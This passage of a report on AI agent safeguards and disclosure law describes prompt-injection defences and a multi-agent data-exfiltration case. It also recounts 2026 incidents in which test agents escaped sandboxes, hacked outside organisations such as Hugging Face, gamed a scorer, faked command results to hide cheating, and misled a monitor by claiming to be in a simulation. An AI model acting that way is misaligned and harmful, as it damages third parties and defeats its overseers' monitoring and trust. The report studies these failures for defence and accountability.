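The guarantee also doesn't make the agent's answers true. A hostile email could still cause the model that reads it to leave an important message out of a summary.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's main disadvantage is that agents complete fewer tasks with it. The planning model must write the whole program before it sees any data, so it can't adapt freely to what the agent finds. It also needs each tool's output format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialised ones. With CaMeL on every agent, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average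 drop was 13.4 points.

Weaker models do much worse. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. The agent's own model wrote the rules for Progent, the system of rules for tool calls described earlier. CapLite is the researchers' own design.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
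|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but agents that used it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as agents without a defence. With one model, Granite 4.2, 68% of runs had no working program. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on another defence, reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than lightweight filters.

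These drops in task success explain why a developer might reject a design with such a strong guarantee. A customer whose agent fails three tasks out of four will probably switch the defence off. However, the drop seems to be shrinking as models improve, and losing 13 points may be acceptable for an agent that can make payments.

An attack can sometimes succeed by changing a value within a permitted step, so the 20 successful attacks don't necessarily contradict the guarantee. But they show that a developer who uses CaMeL shouldn't claim that prompt injection is impossible.

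### Several agents, longer rules and smaller models

The guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants over Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their original plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary, with the hidden instruction, in its request to the third agent, which sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

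Each agent had kept to a plan based on the request it received, yet the system failed. Such failures were rare in a larger test, where attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to zero when Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the interpreter to pass instructions and data between agents separately. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test provides little evidence of how well CaMeL protects it. The researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed against the model.

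CaMeL also checks each tool call separately, which makes some rules hard to express. A company might require its security agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer, or to close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. Their software turns the program into a map of all the paths it could take, then uses a model checker, a tool that examines every path, to look for violations. One of their rules is:

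**AG**(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every path". The rule requires that whenever the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, the tool returns that path as a counterexample, and the model can try to repair its plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. An AI model can also translate requirements from ordinary language into formulas, but a person still has to check them.

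Ordinary code enforces Progent's rules, but when Xu and colleagues tested it, the agent's own model wrote those rules, and its mistakes let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Their system, CapLite, instead derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. Before reading any outside data, the model must commit to every action that changes something. Code then blocks an action unless the user's request contains the exact recipient, amount or other value that decides whom or what the action affects.

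An agent using CapLite can't be hijacked into paying a stranger, but if the bank details for an ordinary invoice appear only in the invoice, the agent has to ask the user to confirm them before paying. CapLite doesn't protect the text of messages, so an attacker could still use a document to put false information into an email to the right person.

Guarantees like these are easiest to check when the code is public, as it is for many research systems. When a company announces a similar design for a closed-source product, customers have to trust that the company built it correctly and uses it. Proof-of-Guardrail could help here. If it attested a short permission check instead of Llama Guard, users would know that the check ran and could work out from its code what it blocks.

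### Tamper-evident logs

A company also needs to find out what its agent did, and the agent's own records may be unreliable. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI, in their most permissive mode, could rewrite the transcripts of their own sessions. When the researchers added a forged entry to a saved session and resumed it, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all treated the entry as a message from the user.

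Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank logs by how well they resist such changes:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them.
- At level 2, each entry includes a hash that depends on the one before it.
- At level 3, the system also signs entries or batches of entries, so an outsider can check them without relying on the original system.

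In a level 2 log, the hash of entry *i* is *h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *e*ᵢ is the entry's content and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes from entry 40 onwards, so someone else should keep a copy of the latest hash. Signatures prevent this forgery as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. A developer that holds its own key could still rewrite the log and sign it again, which matters when the developer is under investigation.

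An agent can keep good logs without a delay that users would notice. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which checks each tool call and writes a level 3 record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

An unaltered log can still leave out what an investigator needs. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, encounters a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it. They also prove that when a log omits a field that a rule depends on, such as who approved an action, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. Recording more events doesn't help if they omit the same field.

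A scan of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, has been cited as evidence that agent software is poorly prepared for audits. It produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

This is weaker evidence than the total of 617 findings suggests. The researchers built both the scanner and Aegis, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. The scanner reads code without running it, so its findings are possible flaws, not demonstrated attacks, and only 134 were in its highest confidence tier. It also looked for security problems rather than missing logs. Insecure code may well go along with poor records, but the total doesn't measure how many actions these agents fail to record.

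### Evidence required before a task counts as finished

Customers can use logs to check an agent's claim that it has finished a job. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the software around the model should refuse to accept a task as complete until the record contains specific evidence. A coding agent, for example, would have to show that the developer's tests ran on the new code and passed, and its own statement that they passed wouldn't count.

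Ng and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 11 products or tools and one benchmark. Eleven of the 12 systems record what their tools return, nine record changes to files, and seven keep structured logs. Only two, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and the OSWorld benchmark, document a gate that requires evidence before it accepts the work. Another four have a partial gate.

Recording evidence, unlike requiring it, helps only if someone reads the records. A developer who receives 30 finished tasks a day may stop opening the logs, whereas an automatic gate checks every task. But the gate catches only problems that its tests cover. Copilot's gate relies largely on tests that its customers set up, and if those tests don't cover security, the agent can pass them with code that leaks passwords.

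Like the AI Agent Index, the review covers only what companies document. It also doesn't score whether the logs resist tampering, so a product could get full marks for a structured log that its agent can rewrite.

### Signed web requests

Some cryptographic evidence concerns only an agent's identity. ChatGPT Agent, for example, signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature with a public key. A shop can use this check to admit ChatGPT Agent but block programs that impersonate it.

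The signature doesn't show why the agent sent the request. If a hidden instruction on a web page gets the agent to order a laptop for delivery to a thief, the order carries the same valid signature as an honest one. Signed delegation tokens, which show that a user has authorised an agent to act, have a similar limit. Nian and colleagues point out that the tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not what the agent does afterwards. A shop that receives the fraudulent order can prove which company's agent placed it, but only OpenAI's records could show what the agent had read before placing it.

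## What the incidents of 2026 showed about safeguards

When an agent escapes a sandbox and gets into another company's servers, the claim that the sandbox would contain it is false for that setup. Anyone can see this without the developer's attack set or a certificate.

Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in tests of how well models can hack, which run without the filters included in customer products. The incidents are therefore good evidence about isolation and monitoring inside AI companies, but much weaker evidence about the safeguards in the products those companies sell.

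### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own sandbox, which was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. But agents found that they could leave each other messages in a shared service for installing software, and then reached the internet through a flaw in that service that its maker didn't know about. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process the platform's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

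A third safeguard, monitoring, had picked up the trouble early:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, reported the flaw to its maker and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.
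- On 8 July, agents began getting out again, through a different flaw.
- On 19 July, a tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own systems. The next day OpenAI connected this to Hugging Face, told the company and shut the test down.

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI now says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but in June the tool worked, and the people who read the alert let the run continue.

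OpenAI's new rule addresses this more directly by expecting on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Only an evaluator with access to the alert records could check whether they do.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, check part of its account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

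The investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agreement allowed only seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems were out of scope.

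The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't confirm its claims, including those about safeguards. The two reports came out on the same day, and Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI's at 37 pages and the independent one at 91. A reader could easily mistake the longer report for confirmation of the shorter.

The investigators did careful work within their scope. OpenAI first gave them an incomplete set of about 285 transcripts. When they pointed this out, the company invited them back and supplied a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Other evaluators could use this check to test, without relying on a company's word, whether it has handed over the relevant records.

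The investigators couldn't establish whether the records were complete and authentic. More than 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had faked while experimenting with ways to hide cheating. All the fakes they found were small and obvious. They saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board, but agents had administrator access to the system that stored it by 19 July, and OpenAI made its copy on 20 July. A signed log with a copy held elsewhere would have removed most of this doubt.

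The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR noticed no case of the model deliberately misleading the investigators but can't rule it out. The investigators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

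OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the engagement, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. A reader should probably trust the report's facts and be a little more cautious about its tone.

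METR wants investigations to go further. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes address the root causes, and that it could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations.

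Isolation from the internet should again have prevented these incidents, but this time the agents did not have to break out of anything. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left them connected to the internet. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Checking the connections before the tests began could have exposed the mistake.

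In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

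In September, Anthropic corrected this account in two ways. First, it added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed the relevant transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

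The second correction concerned the cause of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

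To its credit, Anthropic volunteered both corrections. But anyone who relied on the July account would have had the wrong number of incidents and an explanation that was too favorable to the model. A developer's first account of an incident is best treated as provisional, even when the developer is trying to be open.

Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check that part themselves. It has also given METR broader terms than OpenAI did. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that this investigation was under way. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November report on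 the speed of Anthropic's research is a separate project.

### Other tests, other operators

Meta and Google also had cases in tests that Irregular ran. When competing developers hire the same testing firm, a mistake in its setup can affect all of them, and a clean record at one developer may be weak evidence that anyone checked the environment well.

Incidents also happen in government evaluations. In late July, agents acted against real people and organisations during the UK AI Security Institute's own test runs. Anthropic identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and says it plans to assess those transcripts too. A developer that gives an outside tester an unreleased model with the filters off relies on the tester's containment as much as its own. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run such models.

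### Would the products have stopped the attacks?

Both companies say the safeguards they sell would have made a difference. They base this on experiments they ran themselves after the incidents.

OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the software and instructions of a finished product. OpenAI attributes the drop to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage of its report and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It calls the experiments preliminary. It also reports that Codex's auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

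Even if the hundredfold drop is accurate, the attack might still have succeeded. A hundredth of the 700 agents that joined it is seven, and seven might have been enough, because a single agent found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. The attack might also have failed without hundreds of agents to share the work. We can't tell which from a rate per agent, because the agents were helping one another.

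Anthropic's claim became less sweeping between July and September. In July it wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. By September it had tested several of them separately:

| Safeguard | Result on the three main incidents |
|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto-mode classifiers, used in Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
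| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident, caught the others |

The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. A buyer who asked in July whether auto mode would have stopped all three attacks would have received the wrong answer.

Three cases are also far too few to estimate a rate. A classifier that missed 63% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three.

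The people investigating the attack provided some independent evidence that commercial filters react to this kind of material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The staff had to use an open-weight model on their own machines instead. METR's team also ran into OpenAI's cyber classifiers and needed the company to switch them off.

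The guardrails locked out a victim in the middle of an emergency, a drawback that a success rate does not measure. The lockout also makes it more believable that the same filters would have interfered with the attack, although a log full of attack commands is easier to recognise than one step of an agent's work.

GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack, but it ran without the filters that customers get with it. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, estimates in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. None of these experiments tested prompt injection.

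### Who told the public

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in a Fortune commentary, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, that the public knows about these failures "only because the companies involved chose to tell us." They write that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. Both support a bill to license independent verifiers, and Freedman runs Fathom.org, which advocates independent verification. Their claim can still be checked against the record.

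| Case | When it happened | Who made it public, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic on 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic in September |
| UK AI Security Institute's runs | Late July | The institute, by 26 August |

The claim is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face. The company detected the intrusion with its own tools, reported it to the police and published an account within days. Axios reported the story on 20 July in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the day before OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were involved. OpenAI's admission added important information, because Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was behind the attack. But Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's internal package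 service in its own investigation, so its staff might have identified the source without help. Hugging Face later published its own technical account, which Fortune (2026) reported on in July, so readers can compare its version with OpenAI's.

The claim holds up much better for Anthropic's incidents. The two organisations Anthropic contacted first had detected nothing, and the earliest break-in went undisclosed for about eight months. The agents in the July disclosure had mostly used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, which leave less for a victim to notice than hundreds of agents acting at once. A government body made the UK case public, but it was reporting on its own test, so that disclosure also depended on the operator's willingness to speak.

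Even the government can learn of an incident late. Agent access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, dates from June, but the government was not told until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. If the portal held personal records, that would be a long time for the people affected to go without a warning.

Conspicuous attacks tend to become public whatever the developer does, while less noticeable ones depend on the developer searching its records and publishing the result. Comparing developers by their number of known incidents is therefore misleading. Anthropic has four on record partly because it searched its old test transcripts, and a company that had never looked might have none. A licensed verifier could help only if it could search the same records. It would need to search them more than once, since Anthropic had full access to its own records and still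 missed an incident the first time.

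## What law and voluntary commitments require developers to show

Developers largely chose what to tell the public about the incidents of 2026, though the law is beginning to limit that choice. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the makers of the largest AI models to publish or report safety information. Six companies have also made promises in an accord with the White House. But the state laws deal mainly with catastrophes, and a company that says its email agent resists prompt injection faces more legal risk from an older American rule against unsupported advertising claims.

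| Instrument | Who has to comply | What the public gets | Independent check | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | No required publication | Promised, with no criteria for the auditor | None |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Not required | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
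| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Required every year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Only in a voluntary code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US advertising law | Almost any advertiser | Only the advertisement itself | Not required | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |

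The state laws define a large frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company promises four layers of control: internal safeguards and monitoring, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

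One promise that bears directly on agents is that the companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." After the attack on Hugging Face, an outsider would want evidence that the companies are keeping this promise, but the auditor reports to the company's board and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the findings.

It also leaves the audit almost entirely to the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of audit and would benefit from strict qualification rules, but her description fits the published wording. A signatory could keep the promise by giving a team of specialists six months with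 its logs or by paying a consultancy to interview managers for a week.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A monitor designed to flag only attempts to copy model weights can pass the audit even if agents are breaking into other firms' servers.

The signatories write that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. For now, the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, but falsely claiming in public to have kept it could count as deceptive advertising.

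### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further than any other state law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the House passed it 110 to 0 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

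The audit covers only one section of the Act, although the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. That section contains the duties concerning the framework, reports about new models and truthful statements, but not the duty to report incidents to the state. An auditor therefore has to check whether the developer followed its own framework, but doesn't have to check directly whether it reported every incident.

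The developer chooses the auditor, who doesn't need a state licence. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest." The term plainly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic. It is also unclear whether it covers free services. The California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR had a good reason to accept them, since it needed a model to read the transcripts, but an audit law ought to specify whether such a gift is allowed.

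The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the internal controls and explain the method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

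This would give outsiders their first regular, independent account of whether developers follow their own safety procedures. They would learn much less about ordinary agent safeguards, because the framework deals only with catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If one malicious email caused a popular agent to transfer $500 out of each of 100,000 users' accounts, the loss would be $50 million, a twentieth of the damage threshold.

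The ban on false statements has the same limit. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large frontier developer also may not misstate its compliance with its framework. A claim that an agent blocks 99% of prompt injections would usually fall outside both rules, even if the true figure were 60%.

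Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, and the Act gives customers no right to sue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty for breaking it applies only to large ones.

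### Would Illinois have learned of the Hugging Face attack?

Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under most of the definitions, an incident must involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The public accounts of the July attack describe nothing on that scale.

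One definition that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents faked command results while looking for ways to hide cheating, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition applies to them. Anthropic's incidents fit it poorly, because a misconfigured test gave Claude internet access, so it didn't need to deceive anyone at Anthropic to get out.

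The public would not see a report to the state anyway. The Act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, and the annual reports that Illinois officials must produce from 2029 will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The public in Illinois would therefore still largely depend on companies' willingness to speak, which is Freedman and Hadfield's complaint.

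The Act may do more good inside the companies. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these assessments should cover agents that get around oversight. The Act also protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation. An engineer who knows that nobody reads the monitoring alerts could tell the attorney general if the failure amounted to a serious danger or a violation. Apollo's terms at OpenAI, by contrast, might keep the same information out of Apollo's report.

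### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of any role that third-party evaluators played. It does not require them to use such evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it will not require an audit. Skadden writes that Illinois generally follows both regimes but adds an audit requirement.

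In September 2026, California passed two more laws, both about auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria and procedures for designating "independent verification organizations" (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An organisation may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

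These criteria address the problem of free credits better than the Illinois wording, because the agency must consider whether financial relationships affect an organisation's judgement. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, and take into account any material misrepresentation in its audit reports.

But SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes in its funding, but the report doesn't have to include the organisation's findings about any company. Developers still have one reason to hire such an organisation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to one of the state's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

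The other bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The news site CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Buyers will be able to look up the firm that signed an audit report, which helps protect against fake or unqualified auditors, but they will still have to find out what the firm tested.

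### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's rules cover more models than the American rules do. Anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

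Most of this evidence goes to the European Commission's AI Office and not to the public. The Office can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also ask the Commission to fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that turnover, or $600 million, which is 200 times the highest single penalty in Illinois.

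A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators without success. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a European customer may see no more than an American one.

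NPR reported in the week of the White House accord that no law mandates third-party evaluation and that the EU Act only recommends it. This is broadly right about the duties in force, but Illinois had already enacted a mandatory audit. That audit doesn't begin until 2028, and a developer could pass it without any outsider attacking its model. NPR's summary also omits that, in Europe, companies that have signed the code have committed to outside evaluation unless one of the exceptions applies.

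### The rule on unsupported advertising

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under an FTC policy from the 1980s, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC can win a case by showing that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence when the advertisement appeared, without proving that the claim is false.

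How much evidence a company needs depends on factors including the type of product, the consequences of a false claim, the cost of testing, and how much support experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement claims a level of support, the company must have at least that much. For example, a developer that says "independent tests show our agent blocks 99% of prompt injections" needs independent tests with that result.

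The expert standard could matter a great deal for agents. A developer that had tested its product only against AgentDojo's fixed attacks might once have had a reasonable basis for its claim. Now that Nasr and colleagues have broken 12 defences with adaptive attacks, many specialists would call such a test inadequate. A developer also needs stronger evidence for an agent that can make payments than for one that drafts poems.

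The FTC has already used these principles against claims about AI and security:

- Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% on general content.
- IntelliVision claimed that photos and videos couldn't fool its facial recognition software. In 2024 the FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for this.
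- Evolv sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had exaggerated their ability to find weapons and ignore harmless objects, and that a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing.
- Zoom claimed to offer end-to-end encryption. The FTC alleged in 2020 that Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings.

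All four companies settled. IntelliVision's case is the closest to prompt injection, because the company had claimed that a safeguard would defeat attempts to trick it. Evolv's case shows that the rule also protects organisations that buy a product, so a software vendor can't escape it by selling only to businesses.

The rule has two weaknesses as a check on safeguards. The advertiser must have the evidence but doesn't have to publish it, so a customer who doubts the 99% can complain to the FTC but can't demand the test results. And a first violation usually leads to an order to stop making such claims, with fines only if the company breaks the order. Zoom's settlement did require regular outside assessments of its security. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, but they generally have to prove that the claim is false or misleading, which is hard without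 the developer's attack set.

Developers can avoid having to support a claim with evidence by wording it vaguely. "Enterprise-grade protection" is so imprecise that the FTC might struggle to say what evidence the claim requires. The law therefore gives cautious developers some reason not to publish figures, even though outsiders need them.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The inquiry doesn't establish that any of them broke the law. But the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, so it could compare what they told customers about their safeguards with what their own tests had found.

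### Companies that build on someone else's model

Most agent vendors fall outside the frontier laws because they haven't trained a frontier model. HubSpot exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, but its agent, Breeze, runs on OpenAI's models. California, New York and Illinois therefore place duties on OpenAI for the model but not on HubSpot for the agent. The accord doesn't cover HubSpot either, because it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models.

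OpenAI's duties don't fill the gap either. A report on one of its models covers catastrophic risks, and Illinois excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. If a flaw in HubSpot's approval settings let a hostile email change customer records, no frontier AI law would require either company to disclose it.

The legal status of a vendor that heavily retrains someone else's model is less certain. Illinois counts the computing power used for both the original training run and later changes, so a small company that adapts a frontier model might count as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, but it would not have to publish a safety assessment unless its revenue also exceeded $500 million.

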